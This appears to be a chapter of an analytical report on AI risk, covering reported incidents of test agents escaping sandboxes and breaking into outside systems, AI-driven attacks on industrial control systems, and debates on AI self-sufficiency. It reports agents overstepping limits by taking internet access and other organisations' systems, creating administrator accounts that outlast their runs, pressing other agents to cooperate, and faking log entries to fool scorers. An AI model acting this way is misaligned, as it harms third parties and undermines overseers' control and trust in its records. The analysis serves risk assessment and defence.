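In a break-in of this kind, the agent first has to reach the internet and then get into somebody else's system. The argument that an AI has only the powers people give it is not equally strong at both steps, so the table lists them separately.

| Case | How the agent reached the internet | How it entered other people's systems | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Taken | Taken, partly with passwords left exposed online | Hugging Face |
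| Anthropic's models and three organisations | Left open by mistake | Taken | Anthropic, up to three months later |
| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test | Left open by mistake | Taken | Irregular, which told OpenAI |
| Other laboratories' models in Irregular's tests | Probably left open by mistake | Unclear | Irregular, which told OpenAI |
| Agents in AISI's 122 runs | Granted | Attempted; the most serious attempts failed | AISI's security staff and a project maintainer |
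| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | Unclear | Taken | Unclear |

In every case where we know how the agents reached the internet, except the Hugging Face case, people had given them access, knowingly or not. But none of the victims whose systems the agents then entered had agreed to take part in a test.

The victims had also left their systems exposed, some with weak passwords. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a cloud service run by Modal as a staging post. Modal's technology chief told Reuters, in a statement Willison quotes, that one of its customers had left open a service on which anyone on the internet could run code. OpenAI's staff could have known every setting in their own sandbox without knowing about that service, so what an agent can reach depends partly on the carelessness of people who have never heard of it.

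### Reckless operators or failed limits?

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the people who ran the experiments. He argues that millions of software developers use AI agents every day with few problems, whereas OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many agents into "poorly fenced digital wilds". He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one will finish a navigation challenge without crashing. He expects more hacking trouble if the companies continue this way, but no catastrophe, and he thinks the harm is entirely avoidable. If he is right, the incidents support the claim that people decide an AI's powers, and the people in these cases decided badly.

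OpenAI's own timeline gives him a good deal of support. The company's agents had been passing each other notes since May, and on 26 May a team saw one of them using the board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. By then agents had taken control of the internal server that held the board. They kept control until 4 July, when their traffic overloaded it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the problems it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

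A reader who commented on Newport's essay thinks companies have to run such tests because rivals, criminals or foreign states will use agents this way anyway. This may justify the tests, but it hardly justifies running them carelessly. The reader's other point is stronger. Newport blames the beliefs of two eccentric companies that think they are building a superintelligence, but the reader says agents from other developers have broken out of their sandboxes too. AISI, a government body whose job is to find such dangers, made a similar mistake, which is even harder to reconcile with Newport's account.

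The more direct reply to Newport is that most of the operators believed the limits were in place. Anthropic and Irregular meant to withhold internet access and told the model they had done so. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct route to the internet and had just fixed a flaw in the server the agents had used to get around the block. Newport's argument relies on people like these, who understood AI well and chose to withhold a dangerous power, but their agents had it anyway.

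AISI's case supports Newport's argument. Its staff deliberately gave the agents internet access after judging the risk acceptable with earlier models, and they say they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The agents contacted people through a channel meant for downloading tools, much as Noah Smith's bank robber might use a channel built for ordinary programming. Without internet access, Mythos 5 would not have contacted anyone outside AISI.

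The break-ins from Irregular's environment are evidence for both sides. Nobody checked the connection properly, which is the kind of negligence Newport has in mind, and Anthropic lists several checks that could have caught the problem. But people can choose an AI's powers only if their choice matches what the machine can really do. In this case the two stopped matching in April, and nobody found out until July.

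Hugging Face is the hardest case for Newport's argument. The agents got internet access through a flaw in the server that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about. OpenAI had responded to the first compromise roughly as a competent firm would, by withdrawing a shared login, blocking the weak points and telling the maker. Within two days of the tests restarting, agents had found another way through. Newport could fairly answer that OpenAI should not have restarted the tests. That would have worked, but not running the agents is a much more drastic way to limit their powers than leaving out a channel.

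Newport and his critics are partly answering different questions. He asks who was to blame, and his answer is mostly right. But the argument that the risk is limited depends on AI agents not gaining access that people withhold from them. If a bank's staff forget to lock the vault and the money is stolen, the staff are at fault, but the customers' money is still gone. Human carelessness is consistent with limited risk only if ordinary care would prevent unauthorized access, and the two days after 7 July are evidence that it may not.

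One of OpenAI's findings supports Newport's remark that ordinary agents give little trouble. After the incident, the company repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers get. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into things they should not touch fell to less than a hundredth of what it had been. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. However, the instructions work by making the agent less willing to break in, not by removing its access. Limiting access was attractive because nobody would need to know how a system tends to behave, but in this case the improvement came mostly from changing that tendency.

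### What the agents did not do

People who fear a loss of control imagine an AI that gains a lasting hold on its surroundings, pursues power and can act on the physical world. The incidents fall short of this on all three counts, though the point about a lasting hold needs some qualification.

No report describes an agent that kept control of an outside organisation's systems once people there knew about it. Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two days of losing control of its first machine. Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself elsewhere, but when it published, it had not yet made contact with one of the three organisations, so nobody there could have checked.

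Agents kept control for longer inside OpenAI, where they held the internal server for more than a week from 26 June through an account they had created to outlast the run. On 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left in storage, which gave agents administrator access again. The earlier agents did not need to be still running for this to work. The next day OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The agents lost control when people rebuilt the machines, which was easy because people owned the machines and the agents did not resist.

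There is also no sign that the agents planned to gain power for its own sake. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. This all fits with agents trying to pass a test, but they gained a lot of power in pursuit of that small goal. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some acted as recruiters, pressing agents with little working time left to ruin their own chances for the good of the group.

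The agents also researched ways to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small faked entries in about 7 percent of the records they examined. Wherever the agents explained themselves, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not a human. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. Their innocent motive is only partly reassuring, because an agent that gathers passwords to improve its score still has the passwords.

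Later findings do not change this much. Mathur reports that the set-up error in AISI's Zero Energy test put nobody outside the test at risk, because the internet was off. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an "AI-powered hack". That could mean that people used AI to carry out the attack, and the article does not claim that an agent acted on its own.

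Nobody has reported physical damage from any of the agents' break-ins. The losses were passwords, private data, source code and many days of work for the people who had to clean up. The agents were looking for test answers, which are kept on computers, so they had no reason to interfere with machinery such as pumps or furnaces. The lack of reported damage is therefore weak evidence about what they could have done to machinery.

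## How far can a software break-in reach into factories and other machinery?

Computers control the machines in a modern factory, and they are often connected, directly or through several other computers, to the office computers people use for email. An intruder who breaks into the office computers may therefore be able to reach a pump or a furnace. How far the intruder gets depends on how the plant's engineers arranged the connections. An intruder who reaches the machines can do more with them if they understand the plant well.

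### From the office to the machine

The US Army Research Laboratory invented a food factory called AQUA for a war game between an attacking team and a defending team. In *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (2018), the factory makes packaged meals in six processes and has six controllers, which are small rugged computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. Wires connect the machines directly to the controllers. The controllers share a plant network with some workstations, cameras and wireless tablets, and this network has no connection to the company's office or the internet.

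Many real plants have such a connection because managers want production figures and suppliers want to service their equipment remotely. Engineers then divide the network into zones. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, built a test plant in Virginia with office, intermediate and production zones, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The production zone holds the industrial control system, made up of controllers and computers running supervisory software. This software shows operators the state of the process and passes on their commands.

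Firewalls between network zones let through only approved traffic. Closer to the machine, some safety devices work independently of the controllers. A spring-loaded relief valve on a boiler, for example, opens at a set pressure whatever the controller commands. Other safety devices are themselves computers, such as protective relays, which cut off the current when they detect an electrical fault. Many machines also have manual controls, such as a stop button or a switch that lets only a person standing next to the machine operate it.

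Some of these barriers hold up better than others against a skilled hacker. A firewall and a networked relay both depend on software, so they work only if they have no exploitable flaw and somebody has set them up correctly. The relief valve is worked by a spring and can't receive commands, so it limits the harm however skilled the intruder is.

The barriers to a break-in are often missing. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that a group with suspected links to Iran has been connecting to controllers in American water systems, energy facilities and government buildings since at least March 2026. The group didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the controllers were open to the internet and accepted the connection. Some operators then saw false figures on their screens. Owners may not know what they have exposed. Head Topics'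 *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘* covers a November press briefing where speakers said that each factory or warehouse tends to choose its own equipment, and that some companies can't say how many such devices they own.

### Stopping, damaging and redirecting a plant

An intruder might want to stop a plant, damage it, or make it produce something else. Stopping it is the easiest, and doesn't necessarily require access to the machines. In September 2025 an attack led the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its computer systems, and its factories stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion across about 5,000 organisations. No public account describes the attackers controlling a robot or a press. The factories stopped because a car plant needs computers to call in parts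 and keep track of what it has built.

The attackers who blacked out part of Kyiv in December 2016 did reach the equipment. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, attributes the attack to Russia. Staff switched the equipment to manual control and restored power in a little over an hour. Of the two attacks, this one went deeper into the machinery but did less economic harm, because the grid still had people who could run it by hand.

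Damaging a plant takes more knowledge. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The centrifuges had no internet connection, so the program probably came in on a portable drive. 80,000 Hours calls Stuxnet the first malicious software to cause physical damage. Its makers knew the plant in great detail, and The New York Times reported in 2011 that they had tested it on centrifuges like Iran's.

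Two attacks on Israeli targets, which Help Net Security describes from a survey by the security company Kaspersky, show how much the damage depends on the attacker's knowledge of the machinery. At a food producer, an intruder changed the settings of a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system because the replacement compressors did not match the old ones. Sending a command to a valve is easy, but this intruder also knew which valve positions would wreck the compressors. By contrast, ZionSiphon, a program aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, lacks a finished version of the code that was supposed to cause the damage. An error elsewhere in the program also makes it delete itself before it reaches that code.

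Such knowledge used to be hard to reuse. The chief executive of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, says that from the 1980s until about 2021, plants differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to build each destructive attack separately. A substation in Washington, for example, had different equipment from one in Tokyo. This helps explain why physical attacks are rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites the security vendor Waterfall, which counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025.

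Making a plant produce something else is much harder than breaking it. An intruder who controls every computer in a biscuit factory can burn the biscuits or leave them raw, but he can't make batteries with ovens, dough mixers and flour. A car plant is more versatile, but its presses hold heavy steel dies cut for particular body panels, and its robots have grippers made for particular parts. To build military drones there, the intruder would need new dies and grippers, different materials, and instructions for hundreds of steps that nobody at the plant has carried out. New production lines also rarely work the first time, so somebody has to inspect the faulty pieces and adjust the machines.

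The workers are another obstacle, because they would unload the strange materials, fit the new tools and see what came off the line. Any of them could ask a manager about it or refuse to go on. An intruder could forge the manager's order, as fraudsters do to get an accounts clerk to pay a false invoice. But making a new product takes months rather than a minute, and it involves many people, suppliers and bills.

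It is easier to make the usual product badly. In 2017, researchers at Trend Micro and the Polytechnic University of Milan showed that an intruder could make an industrial robot stray slightly from its programmed path, which could cause hidden defects in the goods. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* considers a factory where an intruder may have altered the production records. The machines are undamaged, but the owner can't prove which parts meet the customer's specification, so everything in the warehouse may be unsellable.

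An AI that wanted a particular object would usually do better to order it from a contract manufacturer than to break into a factory's systems. It would need money and a plausible company name, but the manufacturer would already have the tools, materials and willing workers. Breaking into a plant is therefore mainly a way to deprive people of what it makes.

### AI against test plants

In May, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An earlier version of the model had failed to finish it in April 2026, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its skill with machinery. GPT-5.5 did not finish either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among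 strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Even the version that succeeded faced no defenders, and AISI had given it initial access to the network.

Booz Allen's study, published on 6 October 2026, tested AI models on real equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) reports that the test plant had hundreds of devices, including working controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The testers gave the models the network's boundaries and some general direction, but no engineering documents. The models reached all eight of Booz Allen's attack goals. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to taking actions inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, obtained administrator rights, worked out the arm's protective zones and movement limits, and moved it.

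The models also recovered from mistakes. One tried to take over the operators' screens but changed the wrong version of the display. It looked up which version the control room was using, rebuilt its program and succeeded. The same model found a supervisory computer that was already logged in to 14 devices, including every controller the model had identified. It noted that it could send these controllers real commands and "make the operator screens lie." Doing both would be worse than doing either alone, because operators who see normal readings have no reason to use the manual controls.

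The plant's firewalls and separated zones slowed the models down and blocked some of their actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. But the models often found another route. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary commands, as a skilled engineer could have done. The main change was that one run did work that used to take several specialists days.

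Human testers approved every use of a security flaw and every action that could move something. This made the test safe, but it means nobody knows how the models would have done alone. The testers might have blocked a command that would have broken the arm and ended the run. Booz Allen chose the goals and did not name the two models, and it has an interest in the result because it sells security services. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026), an article in the company's magazine, calls for stronger defences against intruders already inside such systems. Eurasia Review rightly says that the experiment needs independent replication.

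None of the goals in these accounts was to make the plant produce something new. The test shows that AI can get through the layers of a plant quickly and command what it finds there. That is enough to stop a plant, but the test does not show that a model can identify which command would ruin a compressor.

Other tests suggest this knowledge is still uneven. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos, another security company, asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts, while the best open-weight model did so in 36.2 percent. The test covered only written plans, which sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have.

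In a test at Forescout, a security firm, researchers used Claude to adapt an attack from one model of controller to another. According to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), Claude needed a lot of human guidance, and the work accidentally destroyed the device. Unfamiliarity with a machine makes planned sabotage harder, but it protects the machine less than it seems to, because someone experimenting with unfamiliar equipment can also break it by accident.

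### AI against real plants

The best-documented case is an attack on the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* explains that an unknown person broke into the utility's office network while stealing data from several Mexican government organisations, and had shown no interest in machinery. The attacker asked Claude to survey the network. Claude found a server that linked the office to the water system's controls, recognised it as a valuable target without being told what it was, and saw that its login page required only a password. Claude then tried many likely passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

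A decent password was enough to stop this attack. Dragos concluded that the AI had contributed no new industrial techniques and that nobody in the field was yet seeing AI disrupt infrastructure on its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* quotes OpenAI as saying that the attacker used its GPT-4.1 model to analyse and summarise the stolen material, and that it has banned the accounts involved.

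Claude explained the server to the attacker and changed what he wanted. He had come for data, but within hours of getting into the office network he had a water system as a target. Help Net Security argues that Claude's explanation supplied exactly the expertise whose scarcity had kept attacks on plants rare. That overstates Claude's contribution, because recognising a way into a control system takes much less expertise than knowing what would destroy the pumps it controls.

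In August 2026 the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, and its partners warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against a widely used series of Siemens controllers. The targets included factories, power and water systems, and food and farm production. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI notes that the activity was mostly exploration and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

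Attackers have caused physical harm this year. In the six months before October, they disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. Investigators may not always be able to tell whether AI was involved, because a script written with AI can look much like one written by a person. On the public evidence, AI has so far helped people find and approach industrial targets, but no one has shown that it damaged a working plant.

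### Robots as a way in

Robots are less tied to one product than other machines, such as ovens, which can only heat things. A robot that walks and has hands can, in principle, turn a valve, plug in a cable or carry a box wherever a person could. An intruder who controlled enough of these robots could use them to do some of the work that a hacked factory still needs people for.

Robots have often had poor security. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including robot dogs and humanoids. The flaw let someone nearby take complete control of a robot, which could then infect other robots within radio range without further human help. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

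For now, hacked humanoid robots are mainly a danger to the people near them, who could be hurt or spied on. The robots are few, need frequent charging, and are clumsy at most factory work. But a weakness shared by every unit of a popular model would become more serious as the numbers grew, because one break-in could then give the attacker control of a large workforce.

### If the tractors stopped

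Noah Smith describes a scenario in which an AI could cause a catastrophe merely by stopping farm machinery. He notes in Noahpinion that nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in the developed world runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of that software before long. An AI could then stop the machines by sending out a malicious update, breaking in, or wiping the programs. Smith thinks that people would begin to starve within weeks and that civilisation would fall soon afterwards. He takes the idea from E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people depend on a vast machine for everything and most of them die when it fails.

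Manufacturers can already disable tractors remotely. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had stolen farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and taken some to Chechnya, where the troops found that the machines had been locked remotely. An intruder who controlled the system used to lock them could lock many machines at once without knowing anything about farming.

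Smith's timing is less convincing. Farmers harvest most grain once or twice a year, so disabling combine harvesters would do damage mainly during a few weeks of summer or autumn. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's cereal stocks at about 30 percent of a year's use, or three to four months' supply. These stocks are unevenly spread, and they can't feed a city if the mills and lorries have stopped too. An attack on the food-processing machines Smith mentions is therefore more worrying than one on tractors. He also predicts hunger for the entire human population, but the machinery he describes is that of rich countries, and hundreds of millions of people live on small farms with few machines. Old tractors without software would still run. The result could be a terrible famine, but it would probably develop more slowly and unevenly than he suggests.

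Smith's hope that people could use a rival company's AI to repair the damage is reasonable for a fault in the code. A rival model could write a replacement in hours, and manufacturers could restore an older version if they had kept a copy that the attacker couldn't reach. But somebody would still have to install it, and many machines accept only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, a code that proves where it came from. If the attacker controlled the signing system or had changed the machines' access controls, there might be no way to load the rival AI's repair, even if it was perfect. Smith concedes that a rogue AI might lock people out like this. Software also can't repair burnt-out parts, such as the controller destroyed in Forescout's test, and replacing a million of them would take much longer than writing a program.

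Smith treats collusion between AI systems as a remote possibility, but it deserves more weight now that OpenAI's agents have helped each other attack Hugging Face. The case shows that AI agents can't be assumed to act independently just because there are many of them. These agents all belonged to one company, though, so it doesn't show that competing companies' systems would cooperate to starve people.

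The practical protections against this scenario are mostly old ones: using machines from several manufacturers with different software, sending updates to a few machines first, keeping backups offline, and giving mechanics a way to start a tractor by hand. They would help just as much against a careless update as against a hostile AI. Manufacturers have some reason to resist manual starting, since a tractor that any mechanic can start is easier to steal.

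### What it would take to kill everyone

Losing a harvest or a power grid could kill a great many people without ending humanity. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer and colleagues. It examines whether an AI could end humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. In a Scientific American article about the work, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that pandemics and nuclear war worry him more than AI doom does.

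The main difficulty for the AI is that there are so many people, living almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places, and the AI would have to find them. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer's team thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics were a bigger threat. The team could not describe a case in which AI would definitely wipe out humanity, but they could not rule it out.

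Vermeer and colleagues found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so; integration with the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants; the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and didn't notice the plan; and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. The Sociable, summarising the report, says that AI could still cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

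To cause extinction, an AI would have to meet all four demanding conditions together, which supports the view that the risk is limited. But it could take permanent control of a society, or kill a tenth of its people, without meeting all four. Readers may also overestimate the protection offered by the condition about physical systems if they take "integration" to mean only connections that people chose to make. Booz Allen's models reached a robotic arm through default passwords, and a real intruder would not have to wait for approval before moving it.

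Breaking into industrial controllers would not be enough for an AI to keep itself running. However many it controlled, it would still depend on people for power and chips unless machines could do those people's jobs.

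## What would an AI gain from controlling automated factories?

An AI that depends on people for power, chips and repairs has a reason to keep some of them alive, and people could cut off its supplies. Controlling enough automated factories would remove both restraints. The threat of a cutoff is weak even before then, because a boycott works only if enough people see the danger and agree to stop work, and the AI could pay some of them to keep working.

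Not needing people would not by itself give an AI a reason to harm them. In Noahpinion, Smith expects that an AI advanced enough to control the physical world would see peaceful coexistence as the better option, because smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. But rich societies are peaceful partly because they gain from trading with each other, and an AI that made everything it needed would gain much less from trading with people.

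### What an AI would have to do for itself

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had dropped dead. Her definition covers machines as well as software. With technology like today's, the AI systems and their robots would have to do at least these jobs without help:

1. Run and repair the power stations and the grid.
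2. Mine and refine raw materials, including the very pure quartz that chipmakers use.
3. Turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light.
4. Build data centres and replace the parts that fail.
5. Make robots for all this work, including robots that repair other robots.
6. Carry materials and parts between the sites.
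7. Cope with new problems, such as an exhausted mine, pollution from their own industry or a solar storm that damages the grid.

Some of these jobs are more urgent than others. If everyone died tonight, the lack of new chips would hardly matter for years, because the existing ones would keep working. The grid would fail much sooner. An AI with a few well-maintained power stations could therefore keep running for a while after humanity died out, even if it weren't self-sufficient, but it would be using up supplies it couldn't replace.

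Each job also depends on others that are missing from the list. A mine needs lorries, the lorries need tyres, and the tyres need rubber. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, the interviewer, Clara Collier, said she found it hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A chip company has good reason to automate its plant, but perhaps nobody has much reason to automate the thousandth small supplier. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of these jobs. She points out that language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. She thinks robots could gain physical skills together in a similar way.

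An AI with the skills to run a power station might still struggle after a plague if people had always run the stations themselves and there were no robots on site. So people's choices about access still matter, but Cotra doubts that people would withhold it for long. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work, and she doesn't think regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough.

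Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, proposes three thresholds for judging how close an industry is to running without people. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all, however badly. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up the work, as it already would in chess. No major industry has reached even the first threshold. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, and without them harvests might fall by well over 90 percent. Without farmers, though, harvests would fall to zero, as they would have in the year 1000. Similarly, a factory can look almost fully automated and still produce nothing without people.

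### How automated production is in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of industrial robots in use reached 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Most are mechanical arms that repeat a programmed movement, such as making a weld. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. China installed 59 percent of these, and the United States, in second place, installed about 6 percent. China's lead is partly deliberate, and its plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robotics central to its industry, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

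This growth is steady but far from explosive. The federation expects factories to install 806,000 robots in 2029, which implies an increase of 7 or 8 percent a year. People still outnumber robots, with a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66 employees (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

A few factories run with almost nobody in them, which engineers call lights-out manufacturing because the machines can work in the dark. Since 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has reportedly run a plant where robots build other robots for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. This falls short of reproduction because the plant gets its metal, chips and electricity from elsewhere, and people deal with whatever went wrong during the 30 days. Cotra mentions that even almost fully automated factories still have someone to pick things up and put them down.

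Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this remaining human work may last because it is cheap. A simple robot bolted to the floor can often do 90 percent of a task if a person puts the box of parts next to it. A robot that could also fetch the box would cost more, break more often and save only a few minutes. He expects people to go on carrying parts, unloading self-driving lorries and repairing machines even as automation reaches 95 or 99 percent of each job. That would be enough for the owners, but an AI that wanted to survive without people would need the remaining work automated too.

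Humanoid robots might eventually do that last part, but they are still rare. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* gives the federation's first count, about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. The count excludes consumer and military models but includes robots without legs if they otherwise look human. Many of the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI models, so those robots did no productive work. Carmakers were among the first to try humanoids, but they typically have fewer than a hundred in a plant.

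Humanoid robots are best at moving about. In August, they ran and boxed at China's robot games. Lee says that dancing, though hard for people, is fairly easy for a robot, while picking something up without crushing it is hard. Robots with less humanlike bodies are used for much more work. The International Federation of Robotics counts almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, with transport and logistics the largest use.

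Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. To meet that forecast, shipments would have to double roughly every 13 months. Two of the best-known models show why that could be difficult. Boston Dynamics has not yet deployed its Atlas robot on a large scale, according to the Bulgarian news site Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Elon Musk has said that nearly all the parts of Tesla's Optimus are new and do not yet have a supply chain.

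### Ten years or fifty?

In their debate, Cotra and Lee use the same definition of self-sufficient AI but disagree about how soon it will arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never arrives.

Lee relies mainly on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human attendants and thin profits held them back. Similarly, Waymo has working self-driving cars but will need years to build enough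 of them and get permission to use them. Delivering lunches is about as easy as robotics gets, so the delay suggests that robots will be slow to take on harder jobs. But each delivery is worth very little. Robots that relieved a shortage of AI chips would earn far more, so companies would work much harder on them.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether robots' bodies are good enough. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their AI is not good enough yet, as was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful almost immediately. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely in many directions.

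The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, agrees with Lee on this point. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars investors are spending to train them. As Collier summarises his reasoning, engineers lack sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data a robot might learn from. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

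People have replied that a robot doesn't need to feel what a human hand feels. Self-driving cars see worse than people but make up for it with radar and lasers, and a robot's fingers could combine pressure sensors with infrared. Lee notes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people gave the world's machines bigger knobs. A skilled person could operate the robot remotely to test whether its body or its software is the problem. If she can connect the cable through the robot's hands, the hands are good enough, but if she can't, better AI alone probably won't help much.

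Brooks's claim also applies only to today's humanoids. He expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people. This doesn't rule out Cotra's forecast, but it means that the factories now preparing to build humanoids may be planning for the wrong design.

Lee considers durability a second huge problem. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger. Lee compares humanoid robots with artificial birds. Engineers can build an aeroplane that outdoes a bird in many ways, but they are far from building a machine that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird.

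Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, used the same comparison in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez but drew the opposite conclusion. Planes are extremely useful even though, after more than a hundred years, they still can't repair themselves as birds do. In his view, robots could likewise remain worse than people in a few respects without this mattering much. That is true of their usefulness, but planes depend on human mechanics for repairs, and a self-sufficient AI would have to replace that help. Robots that wear out quickly also need more repairs, and repairing them is delicate manual work.

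The third disagreement is about tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which setting keeps a particular machine from malfunctioning.

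Cotra's first answer is that companies will want to automate the work of these specialists, so AI systems will have learned much of it before anyone disappears. The second is that future AI may be good enough at learning to start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error. The first answer seems stronger, because a wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced chip plant, and even a brilliant learner may have to wait a long time to see whether a change has worked. An AI would therefore need to learn the work while people were still around to run the plant.

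Lee doubts that replacing the specialists would be very profitable, since most routine work in a chip plant is probably automated already and the plant might not run much faster without people. Cotra and Collier reply that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and other countries lack trained staff. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable but suspects that the knowledge is the hard part.

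Neither forecast is based on a measurement of how many people AI now depends on. Cotra would like someone to count the people and machines at each step of AI's production chain, and to repeat the count over time. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed today. Lee says that rapid growth in humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 7,000 sold in 2025 don't amount to that, but the 90,000 that Bank of America forecasts for 2026 would come much closer. Cotra would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years.

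Cotra also allows for a route without humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades to develop. The possibility makes Cotra's forecast harder to refute, because counting robots wouldn't reveal whether such a technology was coming.
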